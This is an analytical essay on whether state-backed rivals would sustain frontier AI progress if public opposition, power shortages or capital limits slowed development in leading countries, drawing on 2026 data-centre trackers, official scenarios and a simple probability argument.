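# Government-backed AI development and the claim that social and resource limits will not slow frontier progress

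## What frontier AI needs and what could hold it back

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The work requires specialised chips, electricity and money in quantities few organisations can obtain, and it depends on the consent of governments, courts and local residents. Some people argue that opposition or scarcity in one country will hardly matter, because governments elsewhere will fund and protect the same work. Judging that claim requires knowing what the work consumes and which of those things can run short.

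Frontier progress, the rate at which the best AI capabilities improve, is distinct from the spread of AI through an economy and has been much faster. The evaluation group METR tracks progress by the length of software task that a model can finish alone about half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes human experts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for officials, reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The share of British firms using AI has a little more than doubled since late 2023, to about one in four. METR's measure covers software, where a computer can check the answer, so progress in messier kinds of work has probably been slower, though still much faster than adoption.

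A hospital that refuses to use AI slows the technology's spread but does not directly slow frontier development. A law against training models above a certain size would restrict frontier development directly and might not affect the hospital's software. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), points out that disappointing productivity gains from adoption could weaken later investment. Resistance to using AI can therefore slow frontier development, but only through its effects on developers' revenue and investors' confidence.

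### The inputs of a frontier model

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Running the finished model for customers also takes chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and often measure it in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. In May 2026 the largest single site, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company accounts. The group projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee would have 1.1 million from July. A leading site therefore has on the order of a million H100-equivalents, but fewer physical chips, because a newer chip counts for more than one H100. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every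 seven months since August 2024.

These chips sit in data centres, and the largest data centres now draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The record for power capacity doubles every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

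*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. After studying Anthropic's buildout in August 2026, Epoch AI thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June it had found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations that autumn, which would make them more dependent on lenders and shareholders.

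Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, machine-generated training data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, early in the industry's development, but it suggests why following costs less than leading. A competitor who learns what worked can skip many of the experiments that failed.

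Frontier AI also needs data and researchers. The Government Office for Science warns that public text written by people may run out before 2030. Developers are already turning to video, synthetic data (examples that models generate themselves) and practice tasks that a program can mark, and Hobbs and colleagues think datasets can probably keep growing through the decade. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy.

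Energy could limit frontier AI even though it is a small share of the cost, because paying more for electricity doesn't get new power lines built quickly. Hobbs and colleagues report estimates that power will run short first, around 2030, followed by chip production and data at about the same time or somewhat later. A single training run might then need about 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts when the estimate was made.

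### Social limits and resource limits

Resource limits are shortages that slow AI development. Chips are the clearest example. Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced ones, and if developers together want more than its factories can make, some of them have to wait, however much money they have.

Social limits come from people and institutions, through protest, elections, courts, regulation, local permits or workers who refuse to take part. These limits can be real without slowing AI development much. For example, authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion. That is a large sum for a copyright case, but it equals about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at the rate of autumn 2026.

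In practice, social and resource limits overlap. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Google stopped building a data centre in Chile after concerns over its water use, then restarted the planning process from scratch. Water was scarce, but it took objections to stop the project. Limits on power work the same way. A region may generate plenty of electricity and still have none for a new data centre because the planning authority has not approved the necessary transmission line. The developer calls this a power shortage, while people who live along the route see it as a permit dispute. Such disputes are now familiar in several democracies.

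A determined government can remove some limits on AI development much faster than others. It can waive a permit in weeks if its courts and voters let it, but it cannot produce turbines or advanced chips by decree. Technology can also ease some limits. Microsoft has committed to cooling designs for its new data centres that do not evaporate water, with the first sites due in late 2027. Objections over water should lose much of their force where such designs spread.

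Export controls are a political limit in one country that can create a resource shortage in another. They legally restrict the sale of goods such as advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries, and the United States has applied them to China since 2022. It therefore makes little sense to call a country "less constrained" without naming the constraint. China can produce more electricity than any other country, yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

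A developer who is short of chips can make up part of the difference by copying. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities with less compute. Another is to build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them, even if the training data stay private. On 2025 figures, the Government Office for Science estimates that open-weight models match the ability of closed models after about three months, a delay it considers relevant to a race between developers but almost negligible for society's adoption of AI. Both kinds of copying narrow a follower's distance from the leader, but do not on their own advance the frontier.

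### Degrees of government backing

"Government-backed" covers a wide range of arrangements. State laboratories, where public employees train models with public money, are at one end. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon series of models.

The subsidised private firm is the middle case. It has its own owners and customers, but the state helps it with money, cheap inputs or guaranteed business. Moonshot is probably one of these firms. The Government Office for Science describes it, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, as "effectively public-private partnerships", which doesn't specify how much support each company gets or what the state can ask in return.

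Government backing is most limited for private firms that raise their own capital and mainly want the government to remove obstacles. American companies that build large data centres are an example. An executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to speed up permits for such projects. This is much less support than a state laboratory receives, but it may be worth more than a grant to a company with billions to spend and no grid connection.

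The claim that government-backed AI will continue could be true under a broad definition of "government-backed" and false under a narrow one. If the term includes every firm with a fast-tracked permit, most frontier AI already qualifies, and the claim tells us little. If it means state laboratories, the claim is much stronger, because the companies that lead the field today are private.

### Official scenarios to 2030

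Two official bodies have recently published scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, which show what informed planners think could slow progress. The OECD paper has four scenarios and draws on evidence up to October 2025. The British document, dated June 2026, has five. Neither gives probabilities for its scenarios.

| Scenario | Frontier progress to 2030 | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: Progress Stalls | Roughly halts | Present methods hit hard limits, compute and data stop growing, or investment collapses; public caution or policy could also be the cause |
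| OECD: Progress Slows | Slower gains | Methods mature and returns shrink; bottlenecks in investment, infrastructure, energy and data; again, possibly public caution or policy |
| OECD: Progress Continues | Recent pace | More compute and data or new methods, with no serious limit before 2030 |
| OECD: Progress Accelerates | Faster than before | More compute, breakthroughs, and AI that helps to develop AI |
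| UK: Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | Scarce compute, scarce specialised data, limits of present designs |
| UK: Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | Geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of compute |
| UK: Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Recent pace | More compute and better methods, though compute and data begin to bind |
| UK: Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI systems automate AI research |

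Resource limits cause most of the slowdown in both sets, but the two differ on social limits. Hobbs and colleagues allow that public caution or deliberate policy could slow or even stall development, and that fast technical progress could coincide with falling public acceptance. In the British scenarios, public opposition affects the use of AI but has little effect on the frontier. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations hold back from adopting it, but limits in compute, data and design slow the models. In Take-Off, capabilities advance rapidly despite mass protests. In Transformation Economy, planning constraints and high energy prices leave Britain short of data centres, so it relies on computing capacity elsewhere in Europe, but the shortage does not slow frontier progress.

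The five scenarios assume that social limits are weak, so they are not evidence that backlash cannot slow frontier AI. In an annex, the Government Office for Science lists among the conditions for all five that regulation, redistribution or public backlash has not prevented the events described. The document also leaves out any intervention by the British government, because officials are meant to use it to test policies.

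Neither set of scenarios really treats competition between states as a reason that progress continues. None of the four OECD scenarios includes it as a driver. In a separate passage, Hobbs and colleagues write that geopolitical fragmentation could restrict access to computing power, data and skilled people, or could trigger large national investments, and they call both the direction and the size of the effect uncertain. The Government Office for Science gives rivalry more attention, but in other roles. In Open Frontier, conflict cuts off chips and so slows progress. In Take-Off, automated research drives progress, while an arms race as tense as the Cold War leads governments to neglect safety and hurry AI into critical systems. More often in the document, stronger AI intensifies the rivalry rather than resulting from it.

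Neither document supports the claim that competition between states will keep frontier AI advancing at its present pace. None of the nine scenarios includes this effect, and in one of them conflict between states slows progress. The planners may have overlooked it, though, so competition could still sustain the pace.

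## The argument and its premises

People tend to compress the case that rival states will keep frontier AI advancing into the remark that if one country stops, another won't. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Social or resource limits could slow frontier AI in the countries that now lead.
2. Governments elsewhere can remove those limits or outspend them.
3. The programmes those governments back can reach the frontier.
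4. Those governments will not choose to hold their programmes back.
5. Their progress makes up for what the leaders lose, either because their own models take over the frontier or because the leaders, afraid of falling behind, drop their restraint (any deliberate decision to slow, cap or stop frontier development).
6. The rivals will not agree to slow down together.

Premise 1 is a concession that protests and power shortages sometimes matter. Anyone who thinks they never do doesn't need the other premises, since the leaders will then keep going whatever their rivals do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used the term "defeaters" for things that could stop people from building AI they are able to build. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources such as energy. Motivational defeaters arise when people don't want to build the technology, or when they use legal,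 financial or military means to prevent it. Apart from disasters, these two kinds roughly match resource limits and social limits. Chalmers expected energy and money to suffice for a long time. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that any would arise.

Premises 2 to 4 are about the rival's means, ability and will, and a country can easily have one without the others. Whether a rival can keep going depends largely on which limit slowed the leader. If residents block a data centre in the leading country, a rival government that doesn't need its own residents' consent can still build one, but a shortage of Taiwanese chips holds up most rivals too. A rival also doesn't always need a strong programme of its own, because developers might move there with their researchers and designs if local opposition is weaker.

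The two routes in premise 5 work differently. Replacement happens when a second country makes enough progress at the frontier to make up for some or all of the slowdown in the first. A follower can't replace any of the lost progress until it has closed the gap, which is the number of months its best model is behind the frontier.

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival, so they may fear being overtaken even when the gap isn't closing. A government that wrongly thinks a competitor is three months behind may drop its restraint just as quickly as one that is right. Chalmers gives an early example, a discussion he had with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, about whether the US government might try to prevent AI beyond the human level because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power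 got there first. One conversation is weak evidence about actual policy, but the group reached this view without anyone needing to show that a foreign programme was near the frontier.

Premise 6 rules out the obvious remedy, an agreement to slow down. But such an agreement would need to include only the governments that could reach the frontier or host developers who might, not every government that dislikes limits. There may be few such governments at any given time.

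### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The premises can support two conclusions, and a writer can easily argue for one but claim the other. The weak conclusion is that rival programmes make a slowdown at the frontier less likely. The strong conclusion is that a slowdown will not happen.

A little probability shows how far apart they are. For the frontier to slow, limits must slow the leader and no follower may make up the loss, whether because limits slow the followers too or because they are not good enough. So:

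P(frontier slows) = P(leader slows) × P(no follower makes up the loss, given that the leader slows)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance that the leader slows is 0.4. If the followers are weak, the chance that none of them makes up the loss might be 0.9, so the chance that the frontier slows is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the followers are strong, the chance that none of them makes up the loss might be 0.3, and the chance that the frontier slows falls to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

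| Illustrative case | Leader slows | No follower makes up the loss, given that | Frontier slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No followers | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Weak followers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Strong followers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Strong followers, some shared limits | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.19 |

The weak conclusion is almost trivial, because it requires only some reduction in the chance of a slowdown, and even the weak followers reduce it from 0.4 to 0.36. It could fail only if rivalry also hindered the leader, for example through a conflict that cut off its chips, as in the British government's Open Frontier scenario.

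The strong conclusion requires far more. Strong followers cut the chance of a slowdown by more than two-thirds, to 0.12, but that is still about one in eight, which few people would describe as "will not happen". To bring it below one in a hundred, the second number would have to fall below 0.025, which means being more than 97.5% sure that some follower would make up the loss in full.

It is hard to be that sure, because replacement requires a rival to escape the limit, reach the frontier, choose not to hold back, and stay out of any agreement to slow down. If these four premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four are true is only about 0.41. The case with strong followers assumes a combined probability of 0.7, which requires about 0.91 for each premise, and the strong conclusion requires more than 0.99 for each.

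Fear of a rival lowers a different term in the formula, the chance that the leader slows at all. If it cut that chance from 0.4 to 0.2, the total with strong followers would fall to 0.06. But fear mainly weakens social limits, and does little to help a developer whose chips have not arrived.

The second number is a conditional probability, the chance that followers fail given that the leader has already slowed. Whatever slowed the leader may have slowed them too. A war over Taiwan would leave nearly everyone short of advanced chips. A frightening accident might make several governments cautious in the same month, and investors might lose faith in AI everywhere at once. Suppose that 0.1 of the leader's 0.4 comes from causes like these, which would stop all the followers as well. In the remaining 0.3, the followers fail with a chance of 0.3, as before. The chance that the frontier slows is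 then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19. Adding more followers shrinks only the second term, so the total can't fall below 0.1.

Dependence can also help the argument. If restrictions in the leading country send developers and chips abroad, the followers do better when the leader slows, and the second number falls. Opposition to a power line in Virginia does not slow a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The argument is therefore stronger against local limits than against shared ones, and a single figure for "the chance of a slowdown" hides that difference.

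The formula also treats a slowdown as something that either happens or doesn't. In practice a follower may recover only some of the lost months, depending on how far behind it starts and how fast it moves.

### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the strong conclusion, predating the present industry, appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge expected AI to surpass human intelligence by about 2030, but he wrote that machines might never do so if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. He did not consider laws a comparable obstacle. He argued that the competitive advantage of advances in automation is so compelling that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

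Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. That is a bolder claim than the argument from government backing, in which at least one state wants the technology and pays for it. It is also less plausible now, because frontier AI needs gigawatt sites that anyone with satellite images can find, and it is hard to see how developers could keep building them if every government opposed it.

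A more careful precursor to this argument is the technological completion conjecture, a claim about technology in general that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, general advances may open an indirect route or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

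The falling cost of AI shows how this could happen. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. If that continues, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. A small firm could then afford work that only a large state or company can afford now. But the fall in cost depends on research and chipmaking that a serious slowdown might curb.

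Bostrom allowed that the conjecture might be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even while other research continued. A lasting ban would have roughly this effect. More importantly for frontier AI, the conjecture concerns what people eventually attain, not when. A fifty-year halt followed by success would satisfy it, so it does not support the strong conclusion that progress will not slow.

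The conjecture lacks a reason for states to hurry. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, had proposed one in 2015 under the name "military–economic adaptationism". As Genewein and colleagues explain, states that adopt technologies which raise their productivity and power tend to survive and expand, while states that resist them lose influence or disappear. Over time, competition favours such technologies whether or not they are good for people. Dafoe's idea is probably the best theoretical support for the premise that rival governments will not hold back.

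But this kind of selection needs time and a fair number of competitors, and the frontier contest involves few states and perhaps a few years. A large country could stop training frontier models for five years without disappearing. Its leaders might still race because they foresee what selection would do to them, but that depends on their foresight and nerves, which are less reliable than selection. The theory is also about adopting technology, and a country can adopt AI eagerly while leaving others to pay for advancing it.

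*From AGI to ASI* applies these ideas directly to AI. It examines the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at about the human level, to superintelligence (ASI), AI more capable than large organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks in a table, along with the forces that might counter each. One is deliberate slowdown in response to misuse, accidents or public backlash. They write that economic and political pressures and international race dynamics "may override" the pressure to slow, particularly while global coordination and enforcement are lacking.

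They consistently write "may", and they call the weight of every bottleneck in the table an open research question. In the accompanying discussion, they describe harmonised international rules as an elusive and perhaps unrealistic target, and they warn that development could move to places with weaker oversight. Both points support the argument. Yet they also think a large accident, or a credible near miss, could make further scaling politically, legally or commercially infeasible even if it remained technically possible. Their position is close to the weak conclusion and does not come near to supporting the strong one.

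Their table lists race dynamics only as a counter to deliberate slowdown. Against shortages of money, chips and energy, it lists higher returns from using AI, greater efficiency and a large build-out of infrastructure. A rival government could pay for a build-out, but that is a claim about its budget and suppliers, which no theory of competition can establish. The argument is therefore stronger for social limits than for resource limits.

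### Determinism, competitiveness and racing

The argument differs from technological determinism, the view that technology follows much the same course whatever people decide, though the two are easy to confuse. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, takes a purely determinist position in its essay *The future of AI is already written*. It claims that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies humanity will develop and in what order, and that banning some of them will "only delay the inevitable".

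The argument from rival governments depends on much more specific facts than determinism does. It would fail if only one country could obtain advanced chips, whereas a determinist could still believe that the technology would eventually arrive. Mechanize accepts that barriers cause delay, so its determinism is compatible with frontier progress slowing for years. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, argues that people can choose to advance some technologies before others. Even if he is right, a Chinese programme could still make up for an American pause.

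Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard prominent debates about the future of AI as philosophical disagreements over how technology changes, more than about material facts. That seems a fair description of the dispute between Mechanize and Drago, but it fits the six premises less well, since several of them depend on measurable quantities such as chips, megawatts and months.

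The complaint that regulation harms competitiveness is a separate claim about which country's firms win customers and investment. It can be true even if the frontier moves at its usual speed. A European rule might halve the market for European start-ups without affecting the world's best models. Conversely, if a leader that is twelve months ahead pauses for six, the frontier slows but the leader is still ahead when it resumes.

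Another claim is that a country ought to race. Anthropic, itself a leading AI developer, argues that responsibility for the transition to powerful AI should rest with democratically elected governments, and it counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. This judgement about who should lead requires the factual premise that the rival could take the lead, as well as considerable moral and political argument. For a country considering a pause, the closer the rival is, the less a pause would slow worldwide progress and the more it would endanger the country's lead.

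Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready. The group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence, but they deny that rivals make delay impossible. Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with this position, and he adds that the effects of new capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive and the laws in force at the time.

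Someone can accept the strong conclusion without favouring racing. Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a training site that would raise electricity bills across a poor region, and a rival would make up any progress lost by a refusal, so that the frontier moves at the same speed either way. Refusing keeps bills down, while permitting the site brings tax revenue and perhaps some influence over how the technology develops. The government still has to weigh these benefits against each other.

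The strong conclusion would even remove a common objection to restraint. Genewein and colleagues report the worry that capping AI progress would delay advances in medicine and climate science. If another country replaced all the lost progress, the world would get those advances at about the same time, although the country that held back might have to buy them from its rival.

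## Public opposition and scarce resources in the leading democracies

The first premise is that social or resource limits could slow frontier AI in the leading countries. This is easiest to test in the United States, which has the largest data centres. During 2026, opposition to data centres grew from scattered zoning disputes into an election issue, developers struggled to get electricity, and in the autumn investors became alarmed.

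A social or resource limit can delay one site, though a company with several may train its next model at another. It can make each unit of compute more expensive, for example when a company has to build its own power plant. It can also reduce the total compute that frontier developers have on a given date. Delays and higher costs slow the frontier mainly by reducing that total, but nearly all the published figures on public opposition count delayed or cancelled sites.

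### Counting the blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, provides the widest count. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, roughly matching the whole of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, though this was still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months.

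Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only projects that stopped because of community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, as Johnson reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). A third tracker, Heatmap Pro, counted at least 25 canceled projects in 2025, which together would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

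| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, cited by Gizmodo | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 or more | 4.7 GW or more |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 or more | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, cited by TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, cited by Johnson | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | about $64 billion |

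The rows don't form a trend, because they mix cancelled projects with delayed ones that may still open. Dollar values are also a poor guide to lost compute, since a developer can announce a $10 billion campus before it has a customer or a grid connection. Gigawatts are a better measure. If Relae's 16 projects were the same average size as Heatmap Pro's, they would total about 3 gigawatts. Dividing their $64 billion value by Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical gigawatt gives roughly 1.7 gigawatts. For comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks American developers may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, as Davis and Olson reported in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026).

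The trackers probably miss some of the effect, though. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one. Trackers can't count the projects that developers never propose because of these restrictions. The number of opposition groups is also a poor measure of the opposition's strength. It rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but had reached only 843 by the next quarterly report, even though the politics had become much harsher.

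### New York's pause and the local moratoria

New York has gone further than any other state in restricting data centres. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which pauses discretionary state environmental permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until a state department finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline, as the law firm Foley points out in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

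The order has large gaps. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reported that the order does not affect local permits or developers whose state applications were already complete. It also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The legislature separately passed a one-year moratorium with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts. Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year* reported that Hochul had until December to sign or reject it.

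Estimates of the order's reach vary by a factor of twelve. Developers had asked New York's grid operator to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres as of May 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State* (2026). But SemiAnalysis told Davis and Olson that the pause had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt. Most of the difference is probably projects that were never close to construction. The order also doesn't apply to the giant sites in Ohio, Tennessee, Indiana and Wisconsin.

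Local governments have acted in much larger numbers. Davis and Olson count more than 300 local moratoria, 173 of them from June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. Their location matters more than their number. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, looked at four Indiana counties with moratoria and found that none had a data centre, or plans for one beyond an early stage. In Maine, where developers had less than 5 megawatts planned, the legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it in April.

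In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of projects seeking to connect to the state's grid. The audit is adding months to their schedules. It isn't a moratorium and attracted less attention than New York's order, but it may delay more compute because so many developers want to build in Texas.

The resistance extends beyond the United States. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, note pauses on construction in Hamilton, Ontario, and in Thailand.

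### Voters and the courts

Polls show broad opposition to local data centres. In a Gallup survey of March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their local area. The Pew Research Center found that 54% considered data centres mostly bad for the environment by the summer, up from 39% in January. *AI data center map* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives both results. Neither question was about frontier AI, and people who oppose a local data centre may have no view on how large a model a company should train. A Bowling Green State University poll in October was closer to a policy question and found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction.

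Voters acted on these views on 3 November, when communities in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against data centres in all but one, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial projects.

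The issue also featured in larger races. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. It is harder to say how many votes the issue changed, because candidates' promises are better evidence of what the winners may do than of why they won. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had mixed effects in rural counties.

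On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reported, and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. An injunction could restrain frontier development far more directly than a zoning rule, which a developer can avoid by choosing another county. But the court would have to be willing to halt much of an industry under a law about business conduct, and the suit, now three weeks old, has not yet slowed development.

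### Waiting for power

Energy is a small share of a frontier model's cost, so doubling power prices would raise the total by only 2–6%. Households are more exposed, and their bills are one way a resource limit becomes a social one. A resident quoted by Fortune complained that the utility's customers, not the developer, pay for grid improvements.

Delay is the larger problem for developers. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 data centres due to open that year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. It expected 30–50% of them to open late because of power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026), although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

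Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, dispute how newspapers interpreted this research. Their own forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and their forecast for data centres that companies rent from others had changed by less than 5%. They argue that Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, often by inexperienced developers whose schedules were never realistic. They also say that two of the biggest companies alone had more under construction than Sightline counted for the whole country.

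Evidence from Texas gives their point some support. By April 2026 large users had asked the state's main grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts of connections, nearly five times the highest demand Texas has ever recorded. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand. Speculative filings slowed when a new state law required developers to show control of a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. Cancelling a speculative project does not reduce the capacity that developers were actually going to build. SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending, and it published the defence before New York's pause and the midterms. Still, it seems right to distinguish projects with equipment on order from those that have only been announced.

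The same analysts describe one serious project that ran into trouble: Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico meant for Oracle. Its developers planned to power it with on-site gas turbines, split into two systems that were each just below the 250 tons of pollution a year that would trigger stricter rules. State officials found that one system could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 388. They then received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In one application, the choice of turbine models depended on "availability for purchase", at a time when delivery could take several years.

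Oracle dropped the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, which would have to come through a single new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the alternatives. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Each attempt to get around one obstacle led to another, and local opponents slowed every step, so no single objector or shortage caused the delay.

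The supply of new power plants could become a wider constraint later in the decade. Energy developers cancelled 1,891 American power projects in 2025, totalling 266 gigawatts, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). That is about a quarter of the country's existing capacity, though many of these plans may have been as speculative as the data centres in the Texas queue. Only 5 gigawatts was gas, the fuel that data-centre developers such as Oracle want to use on site.

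### The capital squeeze of autumn 2026

AI developers can get around a county's opposition more easily than investors' doubts. On 14 October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue by then. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites the estimate as a sign of overinvestment. Buildings and power lines finished in 2029 will keep earning revenue long after 2030, so the estimate doesn't prove that the money is wasted. But chips lose their value much sooner, and lenders may not be willing to wait.

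Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity for AI, fell 17% the following week. In early November a wider market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory. MacCarthy and Klaus reply that AI shares were already falling before the vote because investors had begun to doubt that revenue would match spending. Reuters reported at the time that investors were worried about financing and returns, and that the Democrats' win might slow construction. If investors really were worried about slower construction, public opposition can make capital scarcer for the whole industry even when it doesn't block any sites.

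So far the squeeze has not stopped the leading developers from raising money. Two weeks after the crash, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering, according to the Associated Press. That would cover the up-front cost of about two gigawatts of data centres. Companies that borrow to build data centres and rent them to others are in a weaker position. Frontier developers that depend on these companies could lose computing capacity even while their own shares sell well.

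### Whether the frontier has slowed

No measurement so far shows that public opposition or scarce resources have slowed frontier progress. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the computing power of the largest site was still doubling every seven months. S&P Global forecast that data centres' demand for power from American utilities would rise by 28% in 2026. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the delays and moratoria but finds that developers are starting new projects rapidly. SemiAnalysis expects 50 gigawatts in 2027, nearly half of which is already at an advanced stage of construction, and developers have signed $1 trillion in leases to support the expansion.

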